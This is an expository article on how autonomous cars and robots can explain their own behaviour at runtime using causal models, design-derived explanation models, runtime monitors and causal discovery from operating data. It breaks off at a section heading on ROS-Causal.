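# Explaining autonomous systems with causal models at runtime

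## What it means for a system to explain itself with a causal model

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, delivery robot or hospital robot, that chooses its own actions in a changing environment with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Engineers would like such systems to explain their behaviour while they are running. One way to do this is to build in a causal model. The model describes which variables influence which others, so it can be used to work out what would happen if one of them changed.

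*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) opens with the example of a self-driving car that moves from the right lane of a motorway into the left after another vehicle cuts in front and begins to slow down. If a passenger asks why it changed lanes, the car could reply that the vehicle ahead was braking, that there was room on the left, or that the left lane was quicker, and all three may be true. Other questions have competing explanations. In *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019), a passenger asks why the car is leaving the highway, which could be because of a traffic jam, an empty tank or arrival at the destination. To pick the right answer, the system needs some account of how its action depended on the circumstances.

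### A lane change in three variables

Let L stand for "the car ahead slows", G for "there is a gap in the left lane" and C for "our car changes lanes". Each variable has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose our car changes lanes exactly when both conditions hold:

C = L and G

This equation is a structural causal model (SCM), a causal model with one equation per variable, giving its value from the values of its direct causes. L and G have no equations because other drivers determine them, so their values come from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) turns equations into a diagram by drawing an arrow to each variable from every variable that appears in its equation. Here one arrow runs from L to C and another from G to C. This diagram, called the causal graph, holds less information than the equation. The graph for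 a car that changed lanes when either condition held, C = L or G, would have the same two arrows, even though the car would drive very differently.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In an SCM, this means replacing the variable's equation with the new value and leaving every other equation unchanged. If a remote operator steers our car into the left lane, that is do(C = 1), and it has no effect on L. Causal models differ from ordinary statistics in distinguishing such an intervention from an observation. Suppose the car ahead slows on one occasion in ten. An observer who sees our car change lanes under its own control can be certain that the car ahead slowed, so P(L = 1 | C = 1) = 1. An observer who knows that the operator forced the manoeuvre learns nothing about the car ahead, so P(L = 1 | do(C = 1)) = 0.1.

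A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The passenger might ask, "Would you have changed lanes if the car ahead had not slowed?" *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the three steps of the standard calculation as abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the facts of the case to recover whatever came from outside the model. Our car did change lanes, so C = 1, and L and G must both have been 1 under the equation. Action is the intervention do(L = 0). Prediction solves the equation again with L = 0 and the gap still in place (G = 1), which gives C = 0, so the car would have stayed in its lane.

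Abduction ties the answer to the case at hand. Suppose that a minute earlier the left lane was clear, the car ahead kept its speed, and our car stayed in its lane. Our car would have moved over if the car ahead had slowed, because there was a gap on that occasion. The answer is weaker for the effect of a slowing car in general. If there is a gap half the time, whether or not the car ahead slows, then the probability that our car moves over when the car ahead is made to slow is P(C = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.5.

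Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels: association (what does seeing X tell me about Y?), intervention (what if I do X?) and counterfactuals (what if I had acted differently?). Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one. Even everyday questions to a robot can belong to a high level. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, place "Why did I do this instead of that?" at the top level.

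This matters in practice because many robots use a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Suppose the table for C shows that our car changes lanes 80 per cent of the time when the car ahead slows and there is a gap, and 40 per cent of the time when there is only a gap. These figures are enough to predict the effect of an intervention, but not to answer the passenger's question. Of the times the car changed lanes behind a slowing vehicle, the share in which it would have done so even if the vehicle had not slowed could be anywhere from a quarter to a half, depending on what produces the percentages. As Pearl points out, determining that share requires structural equations or known properties of them.

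Even with equations, the calculation depends on accurate inputs. Aalaila and colleagues note that the three steps assume a known SCM and noise-free measurements. In their simulations of chaotic systems, small parameter errors sent the counterfactual trajectory far from the true one, although the same method could still accurately track what actually happened. A lane change lasting a few seconds is a much milder case, but the concern grows as an answer requires longer stretches of imagined driving.

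### What a log or a ranking leaves out

Having the car read out its event log would be simpler, but the same log can fit different rules. For our lane change, the log might record that the car ahead slowed, a gap opened, and the car moved left. These entries fit the rule C = L and G, but they fit C = G equally well. A car that follows C = G moves left whenever it can, so it would have changed lanes even if the car ahead had not slowed, which is the opposite answer to the passenger's question.

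A longer log helps, since it will eventually include a gap with no slowing car, but it cannot separate the effects of events that always occur together. For example, a car's brake lights come on when it brakes. If the log contains no exceptions, it fits a car that reacts to the measured speed of the car in front as well as one that reacts to that car's red lights. To tell which it is, someone would have to disconnect the lights of the car in front or know how the software works. Pearl states the general rule that, without causal assumptions, no amount of passive observation yields the effect of an intervention.

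Ranking inputs by importance has a related problem. SHAP, a widely used ranking method, divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs with a formula from cooperative game theory. In the lane-change example, suppose L and G are independent and each is true half the time. Both inputs score 0.375 under C = L and G, and both score 0.125 under C = L or G. The inputs tie under both rules, but if the car ahead had not slowed, the car would have stayed in its lane under the first rule and still changed lanes under the second.

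*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which covers every method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output in this case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. Second, if the model merely sums separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties. For models about as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user relying on such scores may do no better than random guessing at whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. An input with a score of zero may still affect the output. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple linear models, but Bilodeau and colleagues also observed failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend running the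 model repeatedly with altered inputs, which intervenes on the model but not on the traffic around it.

In traffic, the inputs also influence one another. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) traces a predicted lane change back through a chain in which traffic density affects the gap, which affects the time to collision, which in turn affects the manoeuvre. A high importance score for time to collision would not show whether it contributes directly, passes on the influence of an earlier variable, or merely results from the surrounding traffic.

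### Explanation at runtime

In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) define the broader ability of self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime", meaning while the system is operating rather than while it is being designed. They take an explanation of behaviour to include the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps that make up the behaviour. "Our car moved into the left lane because the car ahead was slowing and there was a gap" includes all three. Logs and SHAP rankings do not qualify, because the user still has to work out the explanation. Only 24 of the 105 studies in their review met the definition.

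A system can explain itself even if the component that produces the explanation is a layer added outside the original control software, so long as the extended system generates explanations without a human author. Beyer and colleagues distinguish three senses of "at runtime". A real-time explanation accompanies the action. For example, a display reads "moving left, car ahead braking" while the car is still changing lanes. A post-action explanation comes shortly afterwards, when the passenger asks. A forensic explanation is part of a later investigation, perhaps after the lane change ended in a collision, and may require long analysis.

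Explaining a decision on a real-time display and explaining it to a collision investigator put different demands on the causal model. The display leaves very little time for computation. The investigator has weeks, but needs the model as it stood at the moment of the collision, which will be a problem if the system has since revised it without keeping a copy.

The definition does not require a causal model, and it includes no test of whether the stated reason produced the behaviour. A system could satisfy it by giving a plausible reason that had little to do with its control software. Beyer and colleagues treat cause and effect as central to explanation, but they found no accepted standard for evaluating the resulting explanations.

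### Updating values, parameters and structure

Papers on robots and cars often describe their causal models as "online" or "adaptive". Those words cover three quite different kinds of change.

Updating values means filling in new readings. For example, L changes from 0 to 1 when the radar detects a slower car. Updating parameters means revising the strength or form of an existing influence. On a wet road, the 80 per cent in the table for C might fall to 60. Updating structure means adding or removing variables and arrows. If roadworks close the right lane, our car moves left even though the car ahead has not slowed, and the equation C = L and G gives the wrong value whatever the value of G. The model needs a new variable R, which is 1 when the right lane is closed, and a new equation, C = (L or R) and G.

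A parameter update can hide the need for a structural one. After encountering the roadworks, a system could raise the probability that its causal Bayesian network assigns to a lane change when no car is slowing. Its predictions would improve, but it still could not mention the roadworks to the passenger.

A system may be called "online" even if its causal model does not change at runtime. In *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) describe a service robot that patrols corridors with what they call an online adaptation module. A causal Bayesian network, learned beforehand from simulated data, estimates from the robot's motion how competent its driving would look to a person. When the estimate is low, the module issues different velocity commands. The network stays the same, and Liang and colleagues count its reuse without retraining as a strength.

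Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) do update the model's parameters in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Their robot learns a causal graph in simulation, linking time and place to crowd density, and crowds and obstacles to speed and battery use. It keeps that graph in the real building and re-estimates only the probabilities, from a brief period of observation. When they moved the model from a simulated conference to a simulated airport, they adjusted it with two minutes of data. This is closer to calibrating a robot on arrival than to revising its model continuously. They say that an unmodelled factor such as battery temperature, or people who deliberately block the robot, would require it to relearn the graph's structure.

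The sources mostly propose designs for structural updating rather than demonstrate it. Blumreiter and colleagues propose an explanation model, which links the system's actions to the events that cause them so that the system can produce explanations, and a component that extends this model. If a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather and its explanation model does not include that behaviour, the car can explain the manoeuvre only after a learning algorithm or a human expert has added it. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (2026), on robot learning in general, also distinguishes changing parameters within a fixed framework from revising the framework. In its design, the robot verifies each candidate revision before using it, so that one odd observation does not become settled knowledge.

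### Contrast, mechanism and purpose

Even a correct causal model doesn't settle which cause an explanation should mention. L and G both made a difference to the lane change, and in a fuller model, working steering and a dry road did too. A contrastive explanation narrows the choice by answering "why this rather than that?". *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. The explanation can then leave out everything the two cases share.

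The right explanation for a lane change depends on the alternative the question has in mind. If a passenger asks why our car changed lanes rather than carrying on as before, the answer is that the car ahead slowed. If the passenger asks why it changed lanes rather than braking, that answer is poor, because the slowing was also a reason to brake. The useful answer is that there was a gap in the left lane. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. The paper also allows for contrasts between two real events, as when a passenger asks why the car changed lanes now but stayed behind a slow lorry ten minutes ago. If the left lane was full then, the answer is again that there is now a gap.

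Explanations differ in kind as well as in the contrast they draw. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes mechanistic explanations, which cite what brought the action about ("x happened because y happened"), from teleological ones, which cite the goal the action served ("x happened in order to bring about y"). It separates both from mere description, such as saying that a car stopped because it ground to a halt. In the 2023 example, the first reply to the passenger, "To decrease the time to reach the goal," is teleological. When the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, the system gives a mechanistic explanation, that the other vehicle is slower and is decelerating.

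The three-variable SCM can supply the mechanistic reply but not the teleological one, because no arrow leads out of C and no variable represents arrival time. To state the purpose, the model would need an arrival-time variable that depends on C and some representation of the car's planner comparing the predicted times before choosing. The mechanistic counterfactual, "if the car ahead had not slowed, we would have stayed in our lane", changes a cause of the action, while the teleological one, "if we had stayed in our lane, we would have arrived later", changes the action itself and considers the result.

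### Where researchers disagree

The equation C = L and G was given without a source, but a real system has to get its causal model from somewhere. Some researchers would take it from the system's design, because engineers specify requirements and intended reactions before the system runs. Others would learn it from operating data through causal discovery, the inference of a causal graph from data, because designers cannot foresee every street and corridor. Another group argues that the model should describe how the system decides, because the reasons for a lane change lie in the planner's calculations. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues compare many simulated continuations of the scene instead of using a fixed causal graph, arguing that an SCM of busy traffic may grow intractably large and need frequent recomputation. Theorists of actual causation would first settle what it means for one event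 to have caused another in a particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple counterfactual answer to that question.

These camps disagree on four questions. Can a system keep its causal model up to date while it runs? Do its explanations give the real causes of its behaviour, or only plausible ones? What do passengers, engineers and investigators each need from an explanation? And do explanations help people?

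## The view that the causal model should come from the system's design

Before engineers build a safety-critical machine, they often write a formal model of how it should behave and check it for errors. One group of researchers, most of them at German universities, argues that explanations should come from these models. A design model already records which conditions lead to which actions, so the system can look up the conditions behind an action instead of inferring them from data.

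Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, argues for this view using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Even this simple machine has separate software for its sensors, motors, communication, behaviour and map of the home. If it leaves a room uncleaned, a faulty sensor may have corrupted the map, or a cable may be lying across the doorway. Engineers could not write an explanation for every case by hand without making mistakes, and a method that explained only the mapping software would miss the cable. Schwammberger proposes deriving explanations automatically from models of the whole system, and counts an explanation as correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its environment.

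Some suitable models exist. Schwammberger (2021) describes a controller for self-driving cars that turn at urban intersections, with a mathematical proof that the cars do not collide. UPPAAL, a program that searches through a model's possible behaviours, confirmed that the cars eventually make progress and do not jump the queue.

However, these proofs show only that cars will not collide if they behave as the model describes, not that a particular car on the road does behave that way. Engineers can close much of this gap by generating the car's software from the model. Otherwise they have to test whether the car's behavior matches the model, and an explanation drawn from the model is only as reliable as that match.

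### The MAB-EX loop

Blumreiter and colleagues describe how a system could use such a model at runtime. Their framework, MAB-EX ("Monitor, Analyze, Build, Explain"), adapts IBM's MAPE loop, in which a self-adaptive system monitors itself, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it. MAB-EX keeps the first two phases and replaces the other two with building an explanation and delivering it. Engineers can add it even to a system that never adapts its own behaviour.

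Their example is a driver-assistance system at a stretch of road narrowed by roadworks. Each approaching car registers with an obstacle controller, which replies that the car may pass or must stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks free. The driver must stop because another car is already coming through the narrow section and an emergency vehicle behind it has registered for priority.

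In the Monitor phase, the system records the car's lane and the controller's reply. A larger system might also record sensor readings, commands, previous explanations, and the user's questions and facial expressions.

In the Analyse phase, the system decides whether anyone needs an explanation. The driver may have asked for one, or the system may detect something unusual, such as irregular sensor data or a string of contradictory commands. At the roadworks, the system needs only one rule, which is to give an explanation whenever a car approaches in the driver's lane and the controller refuses entry.

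In the Build phase, the system evaluates its explanation model against the recorded data to find the events that led to the refusal. The result is in an internal format that a driver could not read, so the Explain phase converts it into text, speech, a picture or a message to another machine. This phase uses a recipient model, which records what a given person or group knows and wants from an explanation.

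Another component, Model Learning, revises both models. It adds missing behaviour to the explanation model, as in the earlier example of the emergency manoeuvre in extreme weather. It also changes the recipient model when, for example, follow-up questions show that a driver wants more detail. Blumreiter and colleagues suggest linking the learning components of many systems through a cloud service, so that they can update their models together. The framework describes where Model Learning fits and what it is for, but gives no algorithm for it. This is a large omission because adding a new cause to the explanation model is a structural update.

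### Two ways to explain the same stop

Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two explanation models for the roadworks. The simpler one is a tree of causes. One of the group, Francisco Javier Chiyah Garcia, had already used this kind of tree with other researchers to explain autonomous underwater vehicles to their operators. In the roadworks tree, the root is the event "vehicle stops", and the branches are possible reasons, with more detailed reasons further down. Each node holds a sentence for the driver and a condition on the system's variables. When the car stops, the system checks which conditions are true and collects the matching sentences.

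The other model consists of executable scenarios, short programs that specify how the software must react to events. When a sensor detects the roadworks, one scenario makes the car register with the obstacle controller. The registration activates three more scenarios. The first allows the car to enter by default, the second refuses entry if cars are passing in the opposite direction, and the third refuses it if another vehicle has priority. Both conditions hold, so the controller refuses entry. An engineer has attached a written reason to each refusal, and the system joins the two reasons into one explanation.

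If the driver then asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the system searches the earlier states for the moment when that condition became true and finds that an emergency vehicle registered then. The tree of causes cannot support this search because it describes single states, not sequences of them. Running the scenarios forward could also answer questions such as "When will I be allowed to pass?", though Blumreiter and colleagues only suggest this use.

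Engineers can write the tree at any point in the system's life, with little or no change to the system. But the tree checks only whether a condition holds when the car stops. If the car stopped because of a flat tyre while another car was coming through the narrow section, the tree would list the oncoming car as a reason. The scenarios can avoid this mistake because each refusal can be traced to the scenario that requested it. They do so reliably only if they serve as the controller's actual code, which Blumreiter and colleagues allow for. If they run in a separate explanation layer, they could stop matching the controller's behaviour without anyone noticing.

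Both models list the oncoming car and the emergency vehicle as reasons, but the counterfactual test used earlier for the lane change would reject both. If either had been absent, the driver would still have had to stop for the other. MAB-EX avoids this problem by reporting every reason that applies, but it has no definition of cause to justify doing so.

### Extracting explanations from a timed automaton

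In both sketches, someone has to write the reasons by hand. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) proposes extracting most of the explanation model from a design model that engineers already have. Its example is a timed automaton, a diagram of the states a system can be in (called locations) and the transitions between them, with clocks that measure elapsed time. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true for the system to take the transition, and an action that the system performs when it does. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must remain true while the system is there.

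The automaton is a simplified version of the verified crossing controller. Each car's priority starts at zero and grows while the car waits, and an emergency vehicle starts with a much higher priority. The clock x measures time since its last reset, and t_w, t_m and s are constants.

| Transition | Guard | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Far away → crossing ahead | A crossing is in range | Broadcast our priority, reset x |
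| Crossing ahead → far away | Another car's priority is at least equal to ours, or our path conflicts with another car's | Abort |
| Crossing ahead → manoeuvre pending | No path conflict, and x ≥ t_w | Prepare, reset x |
| Manoeuvre pending → far away | Another car's priority exceeds ours by at least s | Abort |
| Manoeuvre pending → on crossing | No path conflict, and x ≥ t_w | Start, reset x |
| On crossing → far away | x ≥ t_m | Finish |

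The controller also counts how many manoeuvres it has started and aborted. The locations "crossing ahead" and "manoeuvre pending" both have the invariant x ≤ t_w. Together with the guard x ≥ t_w, this makes a car that does not abort move on after exactly t_w time units.

To extract explanations, Schwammberger and Klös link each action to the guard on its transition and to any invariant of the location that the transition leaves. A backward search through the automaton then finds the chains of conditions that can lead to the action. For the action "start", the immediate reasons are that there is no path conflict and the waiting time is over.

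The method assumes that the automaton accurately represents every possible behaviour of the system. If some behaviour is missing, the explanations will be incomplete. If the automaton is wrong, the explanations will probably be wrong too, although engineers might use them to find the error.

Schwammberger and Klös develop five versions of the explanation model, EM1 to EM5, for a passenger who wants to understand unexpected behaviour at an intersection. EM1 links every action in the table except the clock resets, and every change to the two counters, to its reasons. EM2 hides the counters, which are irrelevant to what the passenger wants explained. The hiding method is a variation of program slicing, which reduces a program to the parts relevant to one question.

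EM3 adapts the model to passengers as a group. It hides the priority broadcast and the preparation, which they cannot see, and the finish, which they are unlikely to ask about, leaving only "start" and "abort". EM4 adds plain-language labels, usually with an expert's help, so that the guard containing s becomes "another car has a significantly higher priority (emergency vehicle)". An engineer would get a different EM3 and EM4 that keep the internal variables.

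EM5 is the copy for an individual passenger. It starts identical to EM4 and changes during operation, for instance when the passenger asks for more detail or asks the system to hide a familiar explanation. It also has to change when a software update or learning alters the controller. The system could then repeat the extraction from the new design model, if every step were automated. Schwammberger and Klös would prefer to add and remove only the affected parts, but leave the technique to future work.

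The extracted model omits some of the information in the automaton. Suppose our car aborts its turn for an emergency vehicle, and the passenger asks whether it would also have aborted for a car with only slightly higher priority. According to the automaton, the answer is yes if our car was in "crossing ahead" and no if it was already in "manoeuvre pending". The extracted model lists both priority conditions as possible reasons for "abort" but doesn't record which location each belongs to, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Schwammberger and Klös say they will examine whether the model should include some history of states. For now, answering the passenger's question requires running the automaton with a different priority.

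Another weakness is that the labels in EM4 can mislead. A car's priority grows as it waits, so an ordinary car that has waited long enough could exceed our car's priority by s, and the system would tell the passenger about an emergency vehicle that did not exist. To prevent this, the designers would have to set s higher than any priority an ordinary car can reach. The label for x ≥ t_w, "manoeuvre time exceeded", sounds like a delay, but the condition only means that the required wait is over. The proofs about the controller do not cover either label, so the guarantee that Schwammberger wants explanations to inherit does not extend to the words a person chooses for the conditions.

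### Causal diagrams that change during a manoeuvre

The extraction method grew out of a more ambitious idea in Schwammberger's (2021) *A vision about dynamic updates of causal diagrams for self-explainability*. That paper proposed causal diagrams for autonomous manoeuvres in urban traffic that could be revised while the system was running. The diagram would connect the crossing controller's actions to their causes, as EM1 does.

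Schwammberger and Klös write that the original vision paper gave no method for deriving the diagram from the controller and left out details without explanation. They supply a method but no implementation. Two years later, Schwammberger still described the framework as "only conceptual", with example applications to a driving controller and to digital twins (software replicas of physical systems).

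During an ordinary crossing, a causal diagram taken from the car's controller would need only new values, for example when another car broadcasts its priority or a path becomes clear. The rules connecting these conditions to the car's actions stay the same. The diagram's structure has to change only if the controller changes or the car meets something its designers left out. This line of work has not yet demonstrated an update in either case.

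### Announcing a manoeuvre before it happens

More recently, *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour* (Grundt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, run in a simulator, that shows passengers or engineers which manoeuvres to expect before the car makes one. It uses Traffic Sequence Charts, drawings of road situations in which every element has an exact logical meaning. A drawing might show the car behind another, with a line between them marked "less than 25 metres". A "nowhere-box" in the left lane with a car symbol inside it means that no car is there. Software tools can help translate the drawing into a formula about positions and speeds.

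Each explanation consists of a traffic situation, the manoeuvres the car may make in it, and those it may not. Grundt and colleagues call the two groups of manoeuvres "expectable" and "unexpectable". A runtime monitor for each situation checks the car's data against the formula and, when they match, triggers a display of both groups. Permitted manoeuvres have a blue frame if there are several and a green frame if there is only one. Manoeuvres that the model rules out have a red frame.

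They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on one manoeuvre in which a car overtakes a slower van, and divided it into four phases. In the first, the car is more than 25 metres behind the van with the left lane free, and it may either overtake on the left or stay behind. In the second, the car is closer, and overtaking on the left is the only expectable manoeuvre. In the third, the car is changing lanes and should complete the move and begin to pass. In the fourth, it is alongside the van and should pull in ahead of it. Overtaking on the right is unexpectable in the first two phases, and dropping back behind the van is unexpectable in the last two.

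The simulator sent data 20 times a second, and the monitors detected each situation less than a millisecond after the car entered it. Every situation lasted more than two seconds, so the explanation appeared before the manoeuvre it described. The test used perfect sensor data and a single scenario, and Grundt and colleagues did not show the displays to any users. They describe the work as the first concrete implementation of the four runtime phases of MAB-EX. They assumed that an explanation model already existed, and did not address its design or Model Learning.

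The displays are fast, but they do not explain the car's choice. The second phase includes both conditions from our lane-change example, a slower car ahead and a gap on the left. These conditions determine what the car does in the equation C = L and G, but only what it is allowed to do in the chart. The difference is clearest in the first phase, where the display shows overtaking and staying behind as equally acceptable, so a passenger could not learn from it why the car overtook rather than stayed behind.

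### Unforeseen situations

The most obvious objection to all these methods is that designers cannot foresee everything. Blumreiter and colleagues concede that trees of causes cover only the events their designers had in mind. Extracting a causal model from an automaton has the same limit, since the automaton must already contain the behaviour being explained.

Grundt and colleagues have a good partial reply. If no monitor matches the current situation, the system can detect that it has no explanation. It can then record the data for engineers, check for a sensor fault or switch to a safe fallback. This makes it safer than a system that always produces a plausible explanation. Schwammberger adds that another system might supply the missing information.

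The reply fails when a monitor recognises a situation using a formula from which the designers left out a condition. The charts for overtaking contain an example. According to the text, a car changing lanes should not abort and drop back, because the left lane is free. But the formula for this situation does not require the left lane to be free. If a fast motorcycle appeared in that lane halfway through the lane change, the monitor would still report a match, and the system would have no sign that a condition was missing. The display would then mark dropping back as unexpectable just when it might be the safest thing to do.

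Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, offer a different reply that does not require a complete model. They criticise MAB-EX and similar frameworks for often lacking formal mechanisms and automation, and provide an algorithm with public code. In their example, a wind park commands a turbine, but the turbine does something else. The park has a simple model of how the turbine should respond. The turbine has its own model and a list of assumptions about its condition and surroundings, such as the current wind speed.

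The algorithm uses a logic solver to check whether both models can end in the same state while all the assumptions hold. If they cannot, the solver returns a set of conflicting assumptions. The algorithm removes the turbine assumption in this set that the engineers weighted most heavily, then checks again. It repeats this until the models agree, and the removed assumptions form the explanation. If removing the wind-speed assumption restores agreement, the explanation is that the turbine did not comply because of the wind. This is a counterfactual explanation, since without that wind the turbine could have done what the park expected.

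The method makes good use of what designers wrote down, which is a real advance on a hand-made tree. It also tolerates gaps in the models because assumptions can stand in for missing detail. But engineers still have to list the assumptions, and the algorithm cannot discover causes they overlooked. If ice on the blades caused the problem and no assumption covers ice, the algorithm cannot identify it. Several sets of assumptions may also each restore agreement when removed, in which case the engineers' weights influence which set the algorithm reports to the park.

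### Expert labour

Design-based explanation also takes a lot of skilled work. Supporters reply that most of this work is already done, because safety engineers build formal models anyway. Schwammberger and Klös expect a computer to handle every extraction step except the labelling in EM4, and even that might eventually draw on formalised requirements or traffic rules. Grundt and colleagues point to existing tools that help users draw charts and produce the formulas.

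This reply is strong for a crossing controller with four locations and a published proof, but much weaker for a complete self-driving car. Grundt and colleagues themselves say that open traffic and opaque AI components make a complete formal model of such a car infeasible. The extraction method assumes a complete model, so for a whole car it could explain only the parts that engineers had specified. Each kind of recipient also needs a separate version of the explanation model, and someone has to maintain each one.

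Experts also make mistakes on small examples. In the text on overtaking, the first phase applies at more than 25 metres from the van and the second at 25 metres or less, but the printed formulas swap these conditions. A monitor built from those formulas would tell passengers to expect overtaking as the only option while the van was still far away. Formal notation does not prevent such an error, but it makes the error easy to spot for a reader who compares the formulas with the text. A consistency check would not catch it, because the swapped conditions do not contradict each other.

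Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) write in *In Terms of Explainability* that there is no universally applicable definition or guide for developing self-explainable systems. They propose unified definitions and a structured set of requirements as a step towards one.

### Learned components

The strongest objection is that nobody specifies a neural network line by line, so it has no guards or invariants for an engineer to extract. Schwammberger accepts that fitting probabilistic AI into this approach remains a challenge, and that a system that learns during operation will need some explanations that nobody could have built at design time.

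One possible reply is to explain the designed software around the learned part. The vacuum cleaner could report that it skipped the bedroom because the bedroom was not on its map, even if it could not explain why the mapping software had missed the room. Many users could act on that explanation alone.

How well this works depends on where the learned component sits in the system. Suppose a neural network detects other vehicles and signals to the crossing controller whether there is a path conflict. If the network misclassifies a shadow as a car, the controller aborts, and the passenger hears that there was a potential collision. The explanation correctly identifies the signal that made the controller abort, but the passenger can see that the road is empty. An engineer could use the explanation to trace the fault to the detector, but would need another method to find out why the detector made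 the error.

If a neural network chooses the manoeuvre itself, the design contains no rule linking the slower car and the gap to the lane change. A safety assessor can still use the charts of Grundt and colleagues to check whether the manoeuvre was permitted, but finding out why the car made it would require studying how the car actually behaves or how its planner reaches decisions.

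## The view that the causal model should be learned from operating data

Some researchers want a robot to learn its causal model from operating data, because much of what happens to it depends on people, floors and worn parts that its designers can only learn about by measuring them. Engineers can specify how a hospital robot should react to a crowd, for example, but not when visitors will arrive, where they will queue or whether they will step aside. Learning from data would also help with components that have no readable rules, since a robot can record what a neural network does even if nobody can say how it works.

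A robot can also act on its surroundings and record the result. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes robotics well suited to causal research. Robots produce data on interventions during ordinary operation, whereas in other fields such data are often expensive or impossible to get.

### Slow driving and near misses

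Suppose a delivery robot logs 1,000 short periods in a corridor that is crowded half the time. It drives slowly in 80 per cent of the crowded periods and 20 per cent of the empty ones. Near misses with people occur in 20 per cent of crowded periods and 5 per cent of empty ones, whatever the robot's speed.

| | Driving slowly | Driving at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 80 near misses in 400 periods (20%) | 20 in 100 (20%) |
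| Empty | 5 in 100 (5%) | 20 in 400 (5%) |
| All periods | 85 in 500 (17%) | 40 in 500 (8%) |

Going by the bottom row, the robot would explain its near misses by its slow driving, and its operator might respond by making it faster. That would change nothing. If the operator fixed the speed, the corridor would still be crowded half the time, so the rate of near misses would be

P(near miss | do(slow)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

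The calculation for normal speed gives the same 12.5 per cent. Slow driving and near misses go together only because crowds cause both.

Baldo and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated T-shaped corridor. When the junction looked congested, their robot could flash a light to ask pedestrians to make way. Over 100 crossings, it got through 63 per cent of the time after signalling and 84 per cent without, so signalling seemed to lower its chances. But the robot could not tell people from abandoned suitcases when it measured the gap, and it signalled more often when the way was blocked by luggage, which could not move aside. After adjusting for luggage with the same kind of calculation as above, they found that the signal raised the success rate by 6 percentage points.

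The size of that benefit is very uncertain. Most of it comes from crossings with luggage, where the robot succeeded in 5 of 19 attempts with the signal and 1 of 10 without it. Two more successes without the signal would have nearly eliminated the estimated benefit. The simulated pedestrians also obeyed the light every time.

The experiment also shows that a robot's ordinary actions do not automatically count as interventions. This robot decided whether to signal partly by looking at the gap, so its decision was related to the luggage. An action's effect can be estimated without adjustment only if the robot chooses the action independently of the circumstances, for example by tossing a coin.

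### Causal discovery from time series

Causal discovery algorithms look for patterns like the one in the table's first two rows. Once we know whether the corridor is crowded, knowing the robot's speed doesn't help us predict near misses, so speed and near misses are conditionally independent given crowding. A common type of algorithm starts with a possible link between every pair of variables, then deletes the link between any two that test as unrelated when other variables are held fixed. Here it would delete the link between speed and near misses and keep the other two.

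These tests do not determine the direction of the causal arrows. The table would look the same if slow driving attracted curious onlookers and the onlookers caused the near misses. In that case, near misses would occur in 17 per cent of periods if the robot's speed were set to low and in 8 per cent if it were set to normal.

Timing helps separate the two cases. In a time series, the algorithm can treat crowding now and crowding a moment ago as different variables, the earlier of which is called a lagged variable. Causes come before their effects, so arrows can only run from earlier values to later ones. Lags also let the model represent two variables that influence each other. For example, a person's walking speed affects how far they are from their destination a moment later, and that distance affects how fast they walk next.

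ROS-Causal and its 2026 successor, both described below, use PCMCI or a relative of it. Jakob Runge published PCMCI in 2018. The algorithm first searches past values of the variables for likely direct causes of each variable. It then tests every remaining link again while holding fixed the likely causes of both variables. It needs the second round because sensor readings tend to resemble the readings just before them, which can make unrelated variables appear linked. The user chooses the longest lag to consider, the statistical test and how strict the test should be.

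Data from interventions can answer causal questions that timing alone cannot. If the robot picks its speed by coin toss, crowds no longer influence the speed, so any remaining difference in near misses between speeds must be due to the speed itself. This works even if the robot cannot measure the crowd. *From Continual Learning to Causal Discovery in Robotics* (2023) proposes that robots intervene deliberately, add the resulting data to their ordinary sensor data, and relearn the model with each new set.

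### ROS-Causal and its successor

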